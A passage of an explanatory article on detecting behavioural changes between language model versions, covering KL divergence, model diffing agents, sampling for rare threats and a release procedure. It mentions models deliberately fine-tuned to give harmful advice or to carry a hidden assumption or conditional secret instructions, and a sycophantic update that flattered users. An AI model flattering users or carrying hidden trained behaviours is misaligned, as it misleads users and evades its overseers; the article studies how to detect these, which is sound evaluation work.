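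KL divergence is more useful where the models' own probabilities are available, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, 2025) recorded the probability each model gave to 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They subtracted the averages for each model and each passage, then estimated the divergence between two models from the squared distance between their lists of results. The table gives the divergence in bits per byte of text.

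| Models compared | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Same small model trained from different random starts | About 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning (median) | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit compression (median) | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit compression (median) | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type (median) | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type (median) | 2.2 |

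With a scale like this, a developer who measures 0.4 for an update can tell that the change is typical of fine-tuning. The ecological indices have no such scale. Nobody has published typical Bray–Curtis values for model updates, and these would be comparable only if everyone used the same prompts and categories.

The table also shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to its value. Compression and fine-tuning produce almost the same divergence, but people compress a model to save memory and hope that its behaviour stays the same, whereas they fine-tune it to change its behaviour.

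Kishino and colleagues also compared changes in behaviour with changes in the weights. Late in the training of the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public, doubling the number of steps between two checkpoints roughly doubled the squared distance between their weights but raised the KL divergence by only about 11% to 26%. A developer therefore can't use the distance between weights to judge how much behaviour has changed.

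To judge an update, the method needs the probability of every token in a given text, which few companies provide for closed models. It also measures the probabilities a model assigns to passages that people wrote, so it could miss a change in how the model answers users.

### Model diffing

Kernel tests, embedding distances and KL divergence give a number or a yes-or-no answer, whereas model diffing produces descriptions of the change, such as "the new version uses more tables". Much of the earlier work on model diffing compared the models' internals, but some methods need only the models' replies.

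*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on 1,000 prompts from WildChat. In the simpler one, a language model reads both models' replies to each prompt and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis about which model does what. The other method passes the replies through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It then looks for features that occur more often in one model's replies than in the other's.

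A judge model checked every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues report each hypothesis's frequency (how often the behaviour appeared) and accuracy (how often the hypothesis named the right model when the behaviour appeared). Both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had started to give harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis had 100% accuracy, but the behaviour appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%).

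The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the stable release and a later preview. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, and a count confirmed an increase from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies. If replies are sorted into "has a table" and "has no table", the Bray–Curtis value is 0.132, slightly higher than for the whole running example. An evaluator whose categories covered only refusals, caveats and threats would not have measured this change.

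Google DeepMind let a language model choose the prompts itself. Its diffing agent sends a prompt to both models, reads up to five replies from each, and decides what to try next, for at most ten rounds. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence against this. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models. Among the findings were these:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make a weapon. Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.
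- Asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the names and the sexes.

Few evaluators would have put either behaviour on a list in advance. When the two models were identical, the agent seldom reported a difference.

To see what the agent missed, the team gave one model secret instructions that applied only to certain prompts. The agent was better at finding the odd behaviour than at working out when it occurred. In one case, the model switched to British spelling if the prompt contained spelling errors. None of the agent's starting prompts contained spelling errors, and in the published example the agent reported an unrelated difference instead.

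Both groups also tested a Gemma model that its developers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but neither found the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues investigated why and found that few of their prompts could have revealed the assumption, and even those seldom did.

The descriptions from model diffing can serve as categories for the indices, and counting these categories on fresh prompts shows how common each behaviour is. The agent's findings alone can't show this, because the agent seeks out prompts on which the models differ.

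### Five changes and five methods

The table compares the methods on five invented changes. "Kernel test" here means one that compares the text of the replies.

| Change | Bray–Curtis | Jaccard | Regression test | Kernel test | Model diffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers become wrong and 50 become right | Only prompt by prompt | Only prompt by prompt | Yes, if it counts flips | Probably | Only if the flips have a pattern |
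| Threats appear in 4 of 1,000 replies | No | Yes, but chance could explain it | Only with a check for threats and enough replies | No | Unlikely |
| The tone changes but no test fails | Only with labels for tone | Usually not | No | Probably | Yes |
| Quality falls within one category | No | No | Yes, if it marks quality | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A behaviour appears that isn't on the list | Only through "other" | Only if "other" was empty | Only by luck | If it is common | Best chance |

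In the earlier test of 1,000 questions, both versions score 80%, but 100 questions flip between right and wrong, 50 in each direction. Suppose that each version always gives the same answer to the same question. With the labels "right" and "wrong", the pooled Bray–Curtis and Jaccard values are both 0. When calculated separately for each question, each index is 1 for the 100 flipped questions and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.10. This is the flip rate, so the indices add nothing to a regression test that already counts flips. The flips don't cancel out in a kernel test either, but the test may be just as sensitive to new wording in answers that are still right. Model diffing would help if the new errors had a pattern, for example if most were in questions about dates.

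**Four threats.** Suppose that four of the old version's 700 compliant replies become threats and nothing else changes. Bray–Curtis is 0.004, far below its noise floor of 0.025. Jaccard is 1/7, or 0.14, because one of seven behaviours is new, but chance might explain the threats. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split. If the update made no difference, each of the four threats was about equally likely to end up in either version's sample, so all four would be in the same one with probability

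2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125

A different index would not improve on this, because the evidence would still be four threats from one version and none from the other. The evaluator needs to sample more replies. Six threats against none would give a P value of about 0.03. If the true rates are 0.4% and zero, sampling 2,000 replies from each version gives about an 80% chance of seeing at least six threats.

The other methods do worse on this case. A regression test that checks only 200 replies for threats has a 45% chance of finding none. The kernel test of Gao and colleagues used 250 replies per model, which would contain one threat on average. Model diffing looks for recurring patterns, and the harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues found was more than eight times as common as these threats.

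Suppose a model's tone changes, so that the share of replies that praise the user rises from 10% to 40%. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a real change of this kind. Bray–Curtis is 0.30 if the evaluator labels praise and 0 if not. Jaccard is 0 either way, because both versions sometimes praise the user. A kernel test is likely to detect the change, since a compliment at the start of a reply moves every later token to a new position. Model diffing is the best method here because it can also describe the change. Both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested found that the stable Gemini release was more conversational than the preview.

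**Worse quality within a category.** If the new version agrees to write code as often as before but makes more mistakes, every reply keeps the label "complies" and both indices are 0. Regression tests can detect the extra mistakes if they run the code instead of only checking that the model wrote some. An evaluator could split the category into correct and incorrect code, but sorting the replies would require running the same tests.

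A kernel test might detect the change but couldn't show that it was for the worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between MMD and the difference in accuracy on programming problems (R² of 0.39). The MMD between two bad copies of Llama 3.1 8B was large although both scored below 10%, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Model diffing can sometimes detect lower quality. In the Gemma experiment, the simpler method suggested that the fine-tuned model invented more facts, which was right in 72% of the cases where the judge found a difference. This result is a reason to check the model's facts, but it doesn't measure how many are wrong.

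The indices can miss a behaviour that isn't on the list of labels. The stories about Elias Thorne would all be labelled "complies", so the indices would be 0. If the labeller puts strange new replies under "other", Bray–Curtis rises by their share, but Jaccard changes only if the old version had no replies under that label. A regression test might catch the behaviour by accident, for example if the replies break a required format. Model diffing has the best chance of finding it, but the Gemma experiments show that it can miss even a behaviour that developers deliberately trained into a model.

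### Size and direction

None of the distances in this comparison shows whether an update is an improvement. Undoing the sycophantic GPT-4o update changed the model as much as the update itself had, so a developer who blocked every release with an index above 0.1 would sometimes block one that fixes a serious fault.

A high index can still reveal unexpected changes. If an update was only meant to fix the format of JSON replies, an index of 0.128 on ordinary conversations means that it changed much more. Before the test, the developer can write down which behaviours should change and by roughly how much, and then investigate any other change larger than the noise.

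### A release procedure

The following procedure combines the methods. It is a proposal, and no developer has published a test of the whole sequence.

Before sampling any replies, the developer chooses the prompts, the categories, the main index and the limits for severe behaviours. Most of the prompts should come from recent conversations, as in the deployment forecasts of Williams and colleagues. In 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed at least 1.5-fold, those forecasts were closer to the true rate than the previous version's rate was. The developer also needs prompts designed to provoke each severe behaviour, and the usual regression tests.

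The developer next runs model diffing on a separate trial set, so that any behaviours it finds can be added to the list of categories before the main count. The developer then draws an equal number of replies to each prompt from both versions, plus a second sample from the old version to measure the noise. The same labeller labels every reply without being told which version wrote it.

The report should include

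- the pooled Bray–Curtis value and the average over prompts, each with its noise floor and P value;
- the full table of counts, with the behaviours that appeared or disappeared and the number of prompts on which each occurred;
- the pass rate for each group of regression tests, with negative and positive flips counted separately;
- the severe behaviours that neither version showed, each with its upper bound;
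- the settings, the list of categories, and the name of the labelling model.

Beta diversity at orders 0, 1 and 2 is useful if the developer wants to compare several updates. The summary can omit the Jaccard index because the report already lists the new and lost behaviours.

Some results should always lead a person to read replies, whatever the summary figures are.

| Result | What to read |
|---|---|
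| Only one version shows a behaviour | Every reply with that label, and new replies from both versions to the same prompts |
| A few prompts changed much more than the rest | Both versions' replies to these prompts |
| Right answers became wrong | The negative flips, to see whether they have a common cause |
| "Other" has grown | Every reply in it |
| A kernel test finds a change but the index doesn't | Random pairs of replies to the same prompt, because the change probably lies outside the categories |
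| No method finds a change | A random sample from the largest category, to check its quality |

The reader shouldn't know which version wrote which reply until they have noted which one they prefer and why.

Severe behaviours need separate limits because they are too rare to affect an abundance index. A limit should apply to the new version's rate rather than to the change between versions, since a fault doesn't become acceptable because the old version had it too. Suppose the developer allows at most one threat in 1,000 ordinary replies. If the true rate were at this limit, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain four or more threats only about 2% of the time. The new version in the running example has four, so it fails, even though the comparison with the old version was inconclusive.

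The new version would pass only if tests showed that its rate was below the limit. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 3,000 independent replies with no threats, or about 4,700 with one. A limit of one in 100,000, which might suit instructions for making a weapon, would take 300,000 ordinary replies. It is more practical to set a separate limit for prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, such as no harmful replies in 3,000 attempts.

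A developer can require an update to stay within the limits and pass the regression tests before release. The index shouldn't be a condition for release, but an unexplained rise in it is a good reason to delay until someone has read the replies behind it. After release, the developer can count the same categories in real conversations and compare the counts with the forecast, as OpenAI does. A large gap may mean that the test prompts no longer resemble what users ask, in which case the developer should replace them before testing the next update.
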